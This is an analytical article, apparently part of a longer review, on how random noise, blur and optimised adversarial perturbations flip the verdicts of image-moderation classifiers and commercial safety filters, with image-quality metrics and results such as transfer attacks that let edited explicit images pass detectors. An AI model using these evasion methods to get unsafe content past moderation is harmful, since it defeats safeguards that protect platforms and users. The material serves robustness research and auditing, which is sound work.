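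Qu and colleagues added barely visible Gaussian noise to images that seven open classifiers had judged correctly. They capped the change to any pixel value at 0.01, presumably on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than 3 of the 256 brightness levels. Depending on the classifier, between 94.5% and 100% of the verdicts stayed correct. LLaVA, a general multimodal model, had the lowest figure, while all five task-specific classifiers had at least 99.9%. Some of LLaVA's errors may have had nothing to do with the noise, since a model that writes out its answers can word them differently each time. Qu and colleagues tested only one strength of noise, so their result doesn't show how strong it must be before most verdicts start to fail.

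Stronger noise does affect at least one of those classifiers. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026), a study of how to stop image generators from producing unwanted content, tests NudeNet, an open nudity detector, on generated images. NudeNet's average confidence was 0.77 without noise, and it fell to 0.68, 0.51 and 0.25 as the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise rose to 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. An image whose score followed this average would become "safe" before the noise reached 0.05 if the threshold were 0.7, but only after it passed 0.10 if the threshold were 0.5. The average doesn't show how many verdicts would change, because a mean of 0.51 could come from images that all score about 0.5 or from a mixture of very high and very low scores.

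Multimodal models that answer in words can also fail by giving no clear answer. *On the Robustness of Vision-Language Models in Zero-shot Privacy Classification* (2025) tested models on a related task, deciding whether a photograph was private or public. The share of images that got an ambiguous answer, which the researchers had to convert into a decision, rose from 7.07% without any edit to 33.46% under the heaviest Gaussian noise. A moderation system built on such a model needs a rule for unclear answers, and that rule could determine a large share of the verdicts on noisy images. Qu and colleagues, for instance, counted a refusal to answer as "unsafe". Under their rule, noise that made a model refuse would not change an unsafe verdict, but the same edit would succeed against a system that let such images through.

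## How damaged is the image when the verdict changes?

Alecci and colleagues also tested verdicts with a minimum similarity between the edited and original images, because an edit's intensity doesn't measure how bad the image looks. They set this minimum, τ, as an MS-SSIM score. At τ = 0.6, impulse noise changed 30.37% of OpenAI's unsafe verdicts, 31.68% of Google's and 45.53% of Amazon's.

How serious these rates are depends on what an image looks like at 0.6. For most kinds of damage, a score of 0.6 out of 1 probably means a poor copy rather than a moderately good one, though this varies with the picture and the edit.

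### Pixel error

The simplest way to measure damage is to compare two images pixel by pixel. If x is the original, y the edited copy and N the number of pixel values in each, the mean squared error is

$$\mathrm{MSE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-y_i)^2$$

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, expresses the same quantity in decibels, relative to the largest possible pixel value (255 in ordinary image files):

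$$\mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

A higher PSNR means the edited image is closer to the original, and each 10 dB drop means ten times the squared error. Hosseini and colleagues give 20 to 40 dB as the typical range.

Neither measure accounts for where the errors fall or how they affect the picture. In *Image Quality Assessment*, Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004) edited a photograph of a boat in five ways, adjusting each edit until the MSE was about 210, a PSNR of 24.9 dB. The five copies differed drastically in quality. A uniform brightness shift altered every pixel in one copy but hid no detail, while blur and heavy compression permanently removed detail from two others.

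### Structural similarity

Wang and colleagues proposed the structural similarity index, SSIM, which compares small patches of the two images instead of single pixels. For a patch x and its edited copy y,

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)}$$

where μ is a patch's average brightness and σ is its standard deviation, which measures contrast. The covariance σ_xy is high if the two patches are light and dark in the same places. The constants C₁ ≈ 6.5 and C₂ ≈ 58.5 keep the result stable when a patch is almost black or almost uniform.

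The terms with μ compare brightness, and the terms with σ compare contrast and structure together. The software slides a small window across the image, calculates SSIM at each position and averages the results. Only identical images score 1. The score can fall below zero if light and dark areas swap places, as in a photographic negative.

On the boat photographs, SSIM distinguished the edits that PSNR could not. SSIM was 0.99 for the brightness shift, 0.92 for stretched contrast, 0.77 for impulse noise, 0.71 for blur and 0.69 for heavy compression.

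A short calculation shows how the same noise can produce very different scores. Suppose an edit adds random noise with standard deviation n to a patch whose own standard deviation is s. The noise is independent of the picture, so the variances add up and σ_y² = s² + n². The covariance stays at s² because the picture underneath is the same. Average brightness doesn't change either, which leaves only the contrast-structure term:

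$$\frac{2s^2+C_2}{2s^2+n^2+C_2}$$

When the noise is strong (n = 40), the term is 3258.5/4858.5, or about 0.67, in a textured patch such as hair or foliage (s = 40). In a smooth patch such as a clear sky (s = 5), it is 108.5/1708.5, or about 0.06. Both patches have the same squared error and the same PSNR, 16.1 dB.

Texture makes noise harder for people to see. *Quantifying Visual Image Quality* (2021) gives the example of a noisy portrait in which the noise looks much stronger on the face than in the textured areas. An SSIM map of the portrait shows this difference, but a squared-error map does not.

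Blur, unlike noise, lowers similarity more in textured patches than in smooth ones. If it flattens a patch to a uniform grey, σ_y and σ_xy are both zero and the term becomes C₂/(s² + C₂). That is about 0.04 for the textured patch but 0.70 for the smooth one, which had little detail to lose. A picture with large areas of bare skin probably loses similarity quickly under noise and slowly under blur. A similarity floor would then limit noise to a fairly low intensity but allow a lot of blur.

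### Why the audit's score uses several scales

Whether a viewer notices fine detail depends on the screen and the viewing distance. Wang, Simoncelli and Bovik, in *Multi-Scale Structural Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* (2003), therefore compared images at five scales. The software smooths both images, halves their width and height, compares them again and repeats. MS-SSIM multiplies the results together:

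$$\text{MS-SSIM}(x,y)=l_5^{\,w_5}\prod_{j=1}^{5}(cs_j)^{w_j}$$

Here cs_j is the contrast-structure term at scale j, l₅ is the brightness term at the coarsest scale, and w_j is the weight given to scale j.

To choose the weights, the researchers asked eight people, one of them an author, to look at ten sets of small greyscale pictures. Each picture had damage at a single scale, and participants picked one picture from each of the five scales so that all five looked equally bad. The finest scale received a weight of 0.0448, and the middle one received the largest, 0.3001. The researchers call this method "still rather crude".

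The same two patches show how much the extra scales matter. Shrinking an image averages each block of four pixels into one, which halves the standard deviation of independent noise. The calculation below assumes the picture's own contrast stays the same at every scale.

| Scale | Noise, n | Weight | Textured patch (s = 40) | Smooth patch (s = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (finest) | 40 | 0.0448 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
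| 2 | 20 | 0.2856 | 0.89 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.3001 | 0.97 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.2363 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| 5 (coarsest) | 2.5 | 0.1333 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| **MS-SSIM** | | | **0.94** | **0.44** |

The same noise therefore lowers SSIM to 0.67 on the textured patch and 0.06 on the smooth one, but lowers MS-SSIM only to 0.94 and 0.44. A floor of 0.6 is much looser on MS-SSIM than on SSIM, so the same score doesn't mean the same thing on both scales. The floor's effect also depends on the picture. At this noise level, an image made up entirely of the smooth patch would fail the MS-SSIM floor, while one made up of the textured patch would pass easily.

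Blur mostly damages the finest scales. If a blur completely flattened the textured patch at the finest scale and left the other four scales untouched, MS-SSIM would still be 0.86. The score drops far only when the blur is wide enough to remove larger shapes.

The software can also affect the score. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (2021) notes that SSIM has many versions, each involving design choices. *Evaluation of Multiscale-SSIM (MS-SSIM)* reports that two available versions of MS-SSIM differ slightly from Wang's, and tells users to convert colour images to greyscale first. Alecci and colleagues cite the original MS-SSIM paper but don't name the software they used or say how they handled colour.

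*Image Quality Assessment and Color Difference* (2018) points out that SSIM and MS-SSIM neglect colour information, so an edit that changed only the colours could score close to 1. Converting to greyscale also hides some noise. If an edit adds independent noise to the red, green and blue values, the usual conversion formula averages part of it away and leaves about two-thirds of the standard deviation. A colour image with Gaussian noise might therefore meet a minimum similarity score that it would fail if the software scored each colour separately. The conversion does not reduce impulse noise that turns whole pixels black or white.

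LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) is a newer alternative that the audit didn't use. It passes both images through a trained neural network and measures how much the network's internal responses differ, with weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. A lower LPIPS means a closer match.

No single cut-off on any of these measures guarantees equal damage. Zhang, Li and colleagues, in *Perceptual Attacks of No-Reference Image Quality Models with Human-in-the-Loop* (2022), warn that two copies with the same score can have drastically different quality, and that a limit meant to preserve quality has to vary with the image. They tested visibility by showing people pairs of images, rather than relying on SSIM or LPIPS, and counted a change as invisible if participants failed to tell the two apart 75% of the time.

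### The audit's results with a similarity floor

These are the audit's results for impulse noise at τ = 0.6, based on the strongest tested edit of each image that met the floor. The numbers of images are calculated from the percentages:

| Service | First judged unsafe | Changed at τ = 0.6 | Still unsafe at τ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Rekognition | 962 | 438 (45.53%) | 524 |
| Google Cloud SafeSearch | 985 | 312 (31.68%) | 673 |
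| OpenAI omni-moderation | 912 | 277 (30.37%) | 635 |

Amazon's service did worse than the other two by about 14 percentage points, far more than chance would explain in a sample of this size. It did worse even though noise had to remove every one of its labels to change a verdict. The 1.3-point difference between Google and OpenAI is too small to rank them.

These are the only exact rates with a floor in the paper's text. Alecci and colleagues present the others in charts and report that a looser floor raised the success rate for every service. They describe the rates for the pornographic images on OpenAI's model as low under strict floors and rising sharply as the floor drops. That would fit a service whose verdicts mostly hold when an image is lightly damaged but change when it is heavily damaged.

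A coarse grid of intensities makes the rates somewhat too low. Suppose one tested intensity leaves an image at 0.75 and the next lowers it to 0.55. With the floor at 0.6, the audit would use the edit at 0.75 and never test the image near the floor. A finer grid would allow stronger edits that stay above the floor, and some of them would probably change more verdicts.

### From the success rate to damage at the minimum intensity

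The audit measured the minimum intensity ε* without limiting damage to the image, and measured the success rate in a separate experiment that did limit it. Together, the results show roughly how damaged the images were when their verdicts changed.

Write m(x) for the MS-SSIM between an image x and its copy at ε*, and ε_τ for the strongest tested intensity that keeps MS-SSIM at τ or above. Make two assumptions:

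1. Similarity falls as intensity rises.
2. Once a verdict has changed to safe, it stays safe at every higher intensity.

If m(x) is at least τ, the copy at ε* meets the floor, so ε* is no higher than ε_τ. By the second assumption, the verdict is still safe at ε_τ, so the audit records a success.

Now start from a success. The verdict at ε_τ is safe, so ε*, the lowest intensity with a safe verdict, can't be higher than ε_τ. By the first assumption, the copy at ε* is at least as similar to the original as the copy at ε_τ, so m(x) is at least τ. The two conditions therefore pick out exactly the same images:

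$$\mathrm{ASR}(\tau)=\frac{\#\{x: m(x)\ge\tau\}}{\#\{x: f(x)=\text{unsafe}\}}$$

The numerator of the success rate counts only images that have an ε*. Plotting the success rate against τ shows the distribution of damage when the verdict changed. The τ at which the rate reaches 50% is the median damage, if images whose verdict never changed are counted as the most damaged.

Under impulse noise, the verdict from OpenAI's model changed for 277 of the 912 flagged images while MS-SSIM was still 0.6 or higher. For about 631 others, roughly 70%, it changed only after the score fell below 0.6, and for four it never changed. The median score at the moment of change must therefore have been below 0.6. For Amazon's service, the median was probably not far below 0.6, since 45.53% of verdicts had already changed by that point.

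The median minimum intensity for noise, about 0.4 of the tested range, doesn't support the idea that slight noise is usually enough to change a verdict. Of the 908 images whose verdict changed, half (454) changed at or below that intensity. At most 277 of those 454 can still have scored 0.6 or more, so at least 177 had already dropped below 0.6, which the audit counts as a severe edit.

### If a verdict changes back

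The second assumption may fail because some verdicts can return to "unsafe" as the edit gets stronger. In the earlier invented example, the verdict was safe at 0.4 but unsafe at 0.5. If the floor allowed edits up to 0.5, the audit would record a failure, even though the verdict first changed while the image was still above the floor.

The error can go only one way as long as similarity falls with intensity. A success at the floor always means that m(x) is at least τ, since that half of the argument never used the second assumption. A failure no longer means the reverse. So, in general,

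$$\mathrm{ASR}(\tau)\le\frac{\#\{x: m(x)\ge\tau\}}{\#\{x: f(x)=\text{unsafe}\}}$$

and the success rate is only a lower bound on the share of images that changed while still at or above the floor. For OpenAI, at least 30.37% changed with MS-SSIM at 0.6 or higher, and at most about 70% needed more damage or never changed. If verdicts changed back often, the second group could be much smaller, and so could the 177 images in the calculation above.

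The first assumption is safer, since more blur or noise almost always lowers the score. Random noise can be a slight exception, because a new noise pattern at a higher intensity could by chance leave the image a little closer to the original. The argument also requires both experiments to use the same edited copies. Alecci and colleagues used the same 1,000 images in both, but don't say whether they reused the noisy copies.

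The audit could have avoided these assumptions by reporting m(x) directly. A tester who has saved the edited copies can calculate it without sending another query. Averaging m(x) would require the same care as averaging ε*, because an image whose verdict never changes has neither value.

### What an MS-SSIM of 0.6 looks like

Alecci and colleagues conclude that verdicts can change under "relatively high" similarity constraints. That may be fair for the stricter floors in their charts, but an MS-SSIM floor of 0.6 is low by the standards of image quality research. Wang, Simoncelli and Bovik tested MS-SSIM on 344 compressed photographs, which ranged from indistinguishable from the original to highly distorted. Their chart of MS-SSIM against human ratings starts at 0.7, so even the worst of these images apparently scored above 0.6.

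Those photographs came from LIVE, a collection that researchers use to check quality measures against human opinion. *Predicting the Blur Visual Discomfort for Natural Scenes* (2020) describes a later release with 779 distorted versions of 29 photographs, including 145 blurred ones. Each version has a rating from 0 for perfect quality to 100 for bad. The release includes images with white noise, which is similar to the audit's Gaussian noise, but none with impulse noise.

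HDR-VDP's *Comparison of quality metrics for the LIVE database*, published by a project that develops its own quality measure, provides a rough conversion from MS-SSIM to these ratings. It reverses the scale so that 100 is best and fits a single curve to all five kinds of distortion:

$$\text{rating}=\frac{100}{1+e^{-11.19\,(x-0.9037)}}$$

If x is the plain MS-SSIM score, the curve gives about 49 for a score of 0.9, 24 for 0.8, 9 for 0.7 and 3 for 0.6. People would then rate an image at the audit's floor near the bottom of the quality scale.

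That conversion is uncertain because HDR-VDP mentions applying a logarithm before fitting the curve. If x is a transformed score, these ratings are wrong. Treating x as the untransformed score also gives an identical copy a rating of only 75, which suggests that the curve fits poorly at the ends or that x is something else. Because one curve covers all distortions, it can't show whether people would rate a noisy image at 0.6 better or worse than a blurred image at 0.6. The fit was less accurate for white noise, with a typical error of 14 points, compared with 10 for blur.

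A picture can get a very low quality rating and still be recognisable. In the LIVE study of compressed images, participants rated quality from "Bad" to "Excellent" but weren't asked whether they could tell what the picture showed. A speckled photograph of a person could be rated "Bad" and still show clearly what the person is doing.

MS-SSIM also agrees with people better for some edits than for others. HDR-VDP's *Comparison of quality metric* tests several measures on TID2008, a database that does include impulse noise. The table shows how well each measure puts images in the same order as human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none:

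| Measure | All 17 distortions | Gaussian blur | Gaussian noise | Impulse noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-SSIM | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| SSIM | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| PSNR | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

Over all distortions, MS-SSIM does much better than PSNR, which supports the audit's decision to use it as a common limit for blur and noise. For impulse noise alone, MS-SSIM has the lowest agreement of the three and PSNR the highest. Unfortunately, the audit's only exact rates with a floor are for impulse noise. The 277 images that changed above the floor at OpenAI may include some that people would call badly damaged, and the 635 others may include some that people would call fairly clear. Reporting PSNR alongside MS-SSIM would have taken the auditors almost no extra work, since both need only the original and the edited copy.

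*Understanding SSIM* (2020) describes further cases in which SSIM contradicts what people see. Near a sharp edge between light and dark, the score stays high over a fairly wide area despite obvious noise. In dark regions, SSIM can penalize very small differences. MS-SSIM probably shares these faults to some extent, since it uses the same comparisons at each scale. A dark photograph could therefore score below the floor even though a viewer would notice little change.

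### Comparing the studies by PSNR

The earlier noise experiments didn't report MS-SSIM, but PSNR follows almost directly from the amount of noise added, so the figures below are calculated from the published noise levels.

For impulse noise, suppose that a share p of the pixel values turns to 0 or 255 with equal chance. A value v that the noise hits then has an expected squared error of

$$\frac{v^2+(255-v)^2}{2}$$

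This is smallest for a mid-grey value, where it is 255²/4, and largest for pure black or white, where it is 255²/2. The expected MSE therefore lies between p·255²/4 and p·255²/2, and so

$$10\log_{10}\frac{2}{p}\;\le\;\mathrm{PSNR}\;\le\;10\log_{10}\frac{4}{p}$$

The two limits are 3 dB apart for any picture. Neither limit depends on whether the noise replaces whole pixels or separate colour values, because the same share of values changes either way.

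For Gaussian noise added to pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, the MSE is the square of the noise's standard deviation, minus a small reduction where values are clipped at black or white. If an edit instead changes each value by at most 0.01, the MSE is at most 0.0001 and the PSNR is at least 40 dB.

| Study | Edit | PSNR | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues | Gaussian noise, at most 0.01 per value | 40 dB or more | 94.5% to 100% of verdicts stayed correct |
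| *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* | Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.05 | about 26 dB | NudeNet's average confidence fell from 0.77 to 0.68 |
| *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* | Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.15 | about 16.5 dB | NudeNet's average confidence fell to 0.25 |
| Goodman and Wei | Impulse noise, up to 4% | 17 to 20 dB at the highest level | Google's top label was almost never "cat" |
| Hosseini and colleagues | Impulse noise, 14.25% on average | 11.5 to 14.5 dB | Google's labels changed completely |
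| Hosseini and colleagues | Impulse noise, 23.8% on average | 9.2 to 12.3 dB | Google missed the face in a portrait |

The last two rows use the average noise level. Averaging the PSNR of each image would give a somewhat higher figure, because images that failed at low noise levels have a much higher PSNR.

The results conflict less than they seem to. Qu and colleagues found that open classifiers were very stable, but they tested them with noise whose squared error was at most 1/350 of the average that Hosseini and colleagues needed. Their finding is therefore compatible with the collapse of NudeNet's confidence at 16.5 dB, even though NudeNet was one of the classifiers they found stable. Across these studies, random noise had little effect at 40 dB and a large effect below about 20 dB, although the tasks and the criteria for success differed.

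These levels are below the typical range of 20 to 40 dB, yet Hosseini and colleagues judged the objects in their noisy photographs easily recognisable, though they didn't test this on viewers. The noise they describe was heavy and plainly visible, so it seems unlikely that any viewer would have mistaken a noisy copy for the original.

A PSNR can't be converted into the audit's scale without the images. Wang, Bovik and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the boat photograph until the MSE reached 2500, which is a PSNR of 14.2 dB, close to the average for impulse noise in 2017. The noisy copy had an SSIM of 0.30. They then searched for versions of the photograph with the same MSE and found SSIMs as high as 0.93 and as low as −0.54. The highest-scoring version preserved the boat's local structure very well, while the lowest-scoring one reversed light and dark in places.

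Comparisons across different sets of pictures are even less reliable. *In Pursuit of Preserving the Fidelity of Adversarial Images* (Clements and Lao, 2022) reports how 86 people rated images with optimised perturbations, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures, a standard method produced an average PSNR of 32.3 dB, and people rated the results 3.87. On larger photographs from ImageNet, the same method had a PSNR of only 22.9 dB, but people rated the results much better, at 2.24.

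Even among the ImageNet photographs, a higher PSNR didn't always mean a better rating from people. One method averaged 23.2 dB and a rating of 1.67, while another had 24.3 dB but a worse rating of 1.94. Gaps of one or two decibels between studies therefore mean very little. The gap of at least 25 dB between Qu and colleagues' faint noise and the 2017 average is much harder to attribute to the choice of pictures.

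## Why can an optimised change be so much smaller than random noise?

Qu and colleagues added faint Gaussian noise to images, and almost no verdicts changed. When an algorithm instead chose the change to each pixel, within the same limit, it reversed nearly every verdict of some classifiers. The optimised change worked because its small pixel changes all pushed the score in the same direction, whereas the effects of random noise on the score mostly cancel out.

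### The shortest change

The effect is easiest to calculate for a linear scorer, a model that multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

$$f(x)=w\cdot x+b$$

Here x is the list of the image's d pixel values, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. In this section f is a score, and the verdict is "unsafe" when the score is above zero. The images that score zero form a flat boundary between the two verdicts.

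Adding a change δ to the image moves the score by

$$w\cdot\delta=\|w\|_2\,\|\delta\|_2\cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between the change and the weights. To reach the boundary, the change has to lower the score by f(x). A cosine can't go below −1, so the shortest change that does this points directly against the weights:

$$\delta^*=-\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w,\qquad \|\delta^*\|_2=\frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|_2}$$

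Suppose an image has only two pixel values, with weights of 3 and 4, and a score of 10. The shortest change that brings the score to 0 lowers the values by 1.2 and 1.6. This change has a length of 2 and lowers the score by 3 × 1.2 + 4 × 1.6 = 10. Changing only the first value would require a change of length 3.33.

### Why random noise has to be longer

Random noise has a direction too, but nobody has chosen it to match the weights. The squared cosines between any direction and a set of d perpendicular axes add up to 1. A random direction favours no axis, so each squared cosine averages 1/d. If one of the axes runs along w, the typical size of cos θ is 1/√d, and the noise needs a length of about

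$$\frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|_2\,/\sqrt d}=\sqrt d\;\|\delta^*\|_2$$

The factor √d is only 1.4 for two pixel values, but it is about 388 for a 224 × 224 colour image, which has d = 150,528 values. In an image of that size, a typical random direction is 89.85° away from the weights, so nearly all of the noise leaves the score unchanged. A factor of 388 is a difference of about 52 dB in PSNR.

The factor varies from draw to draw. For an image of this size, half of all random directions need more than 575 times the shortest length to change the verdict, and one in twenty needs less than 198 times. These figures assume the tester can subtract the noise as well as add it. If the tester can only add it, half of all draws raise the score, and on a linear scorer, no amount of noise in those directions will change the verdict.

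Most tests of moderation models limit the largest change to any pixel value instead of the total length of the change, but the result is similar. Suppose every weight is +1 or −1 and no value may change by more than 0.01. An optimised change moves all 150,528 values by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score, which reduces it by 1,505. Random changes of +0.01 or −0.01 mostly cancel and typically move the score by 3.9, so the ratio is again 388. The ratio is smaller when the weights are unequal, because changing values with small weights has little effect on the score. It is about 310 if the weights follow a bell curve.

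### How far this applies to deep networks

The calculation for a flat boundary might not hold for a deep network, whose boundary is curved. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) separated the two kinds of robustness in theory, with linear classifiers as one example. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended the analysis to curved boundaries. It proved that random noise still has to be roughly √d times as long as the shortest change, provided the boundary near the image is flat enough.

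They also studied a mixture of random and optimised changes. Someone picks m directions at random and then searches for the best combination of those directions alone. With m = 1 this is pure random noise, and with m = d it is an unrestricted search. For a sufficiently flat boundary, the change needs to be about

$$\sqrt{d/m}\;\|\delta^*\|_2$$

An attacker who can use only 1% of the directions therefore needs a change just ten times as long as the shortest one, so even slight control over the direction makes the required change much smaller than random noise would have to be.

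The experiments agree closely with this formula. With 1% of the directions available, the measured length, averaged over 1,000 images, was 1.04 times the prediction for both VGG-F and VGG-19, two networks for ImageNet photographs. For a small network on the tiny CIFAR-10 pictures, it was 1.10 times the prediction.

There is less evidence for pure random noise. That table stops at 1% of the directions, and the 2016 paper illustrates a single random direction with only one photograph, of a cauliflower that a network labelled "artichoke" after clearly visible noise was added. For a single direction, the theorem also requires an extremely flat boundary. With m = 1, d = 150,528 and a guarantee of 80%, the boundary can curve no more than a sphere whose radius is about 800 million times the shortest distance. With m at a thousandth of d, the required radius is only about 7,000 times that distance.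 Fawzi and colleagues found boundaries that seemed flat enough for the second case, though they judged this from two-dimensional slices because the full curvature is hard to measure.

In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) also covered Gaussian noise and sparse noise, which alters only some of the values, as impulse noise does. They report that their bounds accurately predicted how deep networks behaved, so the factor of √d is a good but inexact guide to the size of the gap for such networks. All of these tests used object classifiers, so they don't show how flat a moderation model's boundary is.

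### Heavy noise works differently

Dividing the noise level that changes a moderation verdict by 388 doesn't reliably give the size of the smallest optimised change, because the calculation assumes a linear scorer and NudeNet didn't behave like one. Random noise raises a linear scorer's score as often as it lowers it, so the average score stays the same. If those scores are converted to confidences between 0 and 1, very heavy noise pulls the average confidence towards 0.5. NudeNet's average fell from 0.77 to 0.25, well below 0.5.

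Heavy noise must therefore have lowered the scores systematically, probably by covering the detail that the model relies on. Much of the noise in the 2026 audit likely did the same. Such noise may change a verdict well before it is large enough to cross a flat boundary by chance, in which case the gap between noise and optimised changes is less than a factor of 388.

The calculation doesn't apply to blur, because blur doesn't change the image in a random direction. It always removes fine detail, and the weights of a model that depends on fine detail will line up with that change far more closely than with random noise.

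### Seven open classifiers under the same limit

Qu and colleagues measured the gap directly on seven moderation models: five conventional classifiers and two open vision-language models, LLaVA and InstructBLIP. For each classifier, they drew 500 images that it had classified correctly, repeated the draw three times, and changed no pixel value by more than 0.01.

The test compared Gaussian noise with three ways of computing a change from the model's gradients, which measure how the score responds to each pixel value. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes up to 100 small steps and keeps the result within the limit. DeepFool also takes up to 100 steps, each towards the nearest decision boundary.

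The table gives the share of verdicts that stayed correct, for real photographs and then for AI-generated images.

| Classifier | Gaussian noise | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 1.000 / 0.999 | 0.497 / 0.313 | 0.002 / 0.001 | 0.170 / 0.115 | 0.417 / 0.357 |
| MultiHeaded | 1.000 / 0.999 | 0.707 / 0.474 | 0.001 / 0.001 | 0.321 / 0.157 | 0.507 / 0.408 |
| SD_Filter | 1.000 / 0.999 | 0.603 / 0.353 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.047 / 0.069 | 0.413 / 0.355 |
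| NSFW_Detector | 0.999 / 0.999 | 0.603 / 0.451 | 0.001 / 0.000 | 0.423 / 0.325 | 0.507 / 0.444 |
| NudeNet | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.105 / 0.076 | 0.000 / 0.003 | 0.092 / 0.082 | 0.299 / 0.290 |
| LLaVA | 0.945 / 0.959 | 0.784 / 0.648 | 0.712 / 0.587 | 0.458 / 0.469 | 0.725 / 0.666 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.995 / 0.999 | 0.621 / 0.648 | 0.472 / 0.565 | 0.163 / 0.324 | 0.563 / 0.634 |

On average, the conventional classifiers kept between 0.299 and 0.507 of their correct verdicts on real photographs, and between 0.290 and 0.444 on AI-generated images. These averages are misleadingly high because they include Gaussian noise, which was harmless. Without it, they fall to between 0.066 and 0.343 on real photographs and between 0.054 and 0.259 on AI-generated images.

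Even the lower averages overstate how robust the classifiers are, because an attacker would use whichever method works best. Under PGD, every conventional classifier kept at most 0.3% of its correct verdicts, so these classifiers have almost no protection against an attacker with full access to them.

The two vision-language models were harder to fool than the conventional classifiers, but this may be partly because the searches against them were weaker. To fool a conventional classifier, the algorithm only has to move one score across a threshold, whereas for a vision-language model it has to change a written answer until a separate language model reads it as the opposite verdict. DeepFool was also more effective than PGD against both vision-language models, while the reverse was usually true for the conventional classifiers. This suggests that PGD missed successful changes within the limit,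 and that a longer or better search might find more.

Qu and colleagues attribute part of the difference to training. NudeNet, which was trained from scratch on about 160,000 labelled images, did worst. The other conventional classifiers build on CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs. This pattern holds for FGSM and mostly for DeepFool, but not for PGD, where the CLIP-based classifiers also failed almost completely.

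They also found that the images whose verdicts changed tended to have lower confidence beforehand, and that AI-generated images had lower confidence than real ones. The linear formula predicts the first finding, because a lower score f(x) means a shorter distance to the boundary for the same weights. The shorter distance may explain why every classifier except InstructBLIP had a lower average on the AI-generated images.

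Further training on labelled images helped considerably, even without the perturbed copies used in adversarial training. A version of LLaVA trained on part of the team's own collection kept 92.6% of its correct verdicts under PGD on held-out images from that collection, and 88.6% on another set. The same doubt about the search applies to these results.

A harmless picture that became "unsafe" lowered each of these shares as much as an unsafe one that became "safe". Subtracting a share from 1 gives what Qu and colleagues call the attack success rate, which covers both kinds of error, whereas the 2026 audit measured the rate for unsafe images alone. The test left out GPT-4V, the study's most accurate model on unedited images, because OpenAI doesn't give outsiders access to the model's gradients.

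### Do optimised changes carry over to commercial models?

Lack of access makes an attack harder, but the linear model shows why it may not be enough protection. Suppose an attacker computes a change on a substitute model whose weights are at an angle φ to those of the target. The change then needs a length of

$$\frac{\|\delta^*\|_2}{\cos\varphi}$$

where δ* is the shortest change for the target. If cos φ is only 0.1, the change has to be ten times as long as the shortest one, but it is still about 39 times shorter than typical random noise. The two models need to agree only slightly on which pixels matter.

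In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues at ETH Zurich used publicly available models to compute changes to images, then submitted the edited images to commercial models. Success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across their tests of identity and sexual content.

The low end of that range comes from a demanding test, in which an edit succeeded only if the model mistook one public figure for another chosen in advance. Edits succeeded 22.2% to 54.4% of the time across four models. The same models failed to name the right person in 84% to 96% of cases, so hiding an identity was much easier than replacing it with a particular one.

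The tests of sexual content are closer to moderation. Two commercial detectors flagged all ten original explicit images, with average confidences above 98%, but flagged none of the 100 edited copies made from them. Three image generators that had rejected the originals accepted between 70% and 100% of the copies, depending on the generator and the kind of edit. The copies come from only ten pictures, so they are not 100 independent tests, and the study didn't include the three services from the 2026 audit.

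The main limit was 8/255 per pixel value, or about 0.031. This is three times the limit in UnsafeBench, and it keeps the PSNR at 30 dB or more. For some pictures with prominent text, the team raised the limit to 32/255. At 4/255, models almost never named the chosen person. So the edits that carried over had to be considerably larger than those that defeated open classifiers with full access.

Zhang and colleagues report no measure of visibility beyond the limit itself and no test with viewers. They acknowledge that the changes are "not fully imperceptible", especially in high-resolution images, and that visibility varied from picture to picture. An image they optimised from random static showed a recognisable figure and fragments of words, so they suggest that changes that carry over to other models may contain faint traces of whatever the model mistakes the picture for. If they are right,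 the property that makes a change work on many models also makes it easier to see.

### Harmless images that get flagged

A small step across the boundary can also turn a safe verdict into an unsafe one. In *MIRAGE*, Nasery, Kumar and colleagues (2026) use this to protect people's photographs, altering harmless pictures so that an image editor's safety filter classifies them as prohibited content and the editor refuses to modify them. With changes limited to 16/255, OpenAI's image editor refused 100% of the altered pictures, xAI's 94.0% and Google's 88.5%.

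They also tried several limits on a set of portraits, which shows roughly where the decisions changed:

| Editor | Refused at a limit of 2/255 | At 4/255 | At 8/255 | At 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 7.1% | 50.0% | 89.6% | 100.0% |
| xAI | 4.8% | 22.9% | 77.1% | 100.0% |
| Google | 0.0% | 16.7% | 75.0% | 100.0% |

For OpenAI's editor, a change of no more than 4/255 was enough for half of the portraits. For the other two editors, the change needed for half of the portraits was between 4/255 and 8/255. The paper calls its changes imperceptible but notes that larger ones leave visible artefacts, and it gives no visibility score. Its highest refusal rates come from the largest change allowed, where artefacts are most likely.

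The false flags persisted after slight blur, heavy JPEG compression and halving the image's size, all of which left the refusal rate at 100% for the three editors. Greyscale lowered it to between 77.1% and 89.6%. However, someone with access to open models could remove most of the protection, bringing refusals down to about 6% to 11%.

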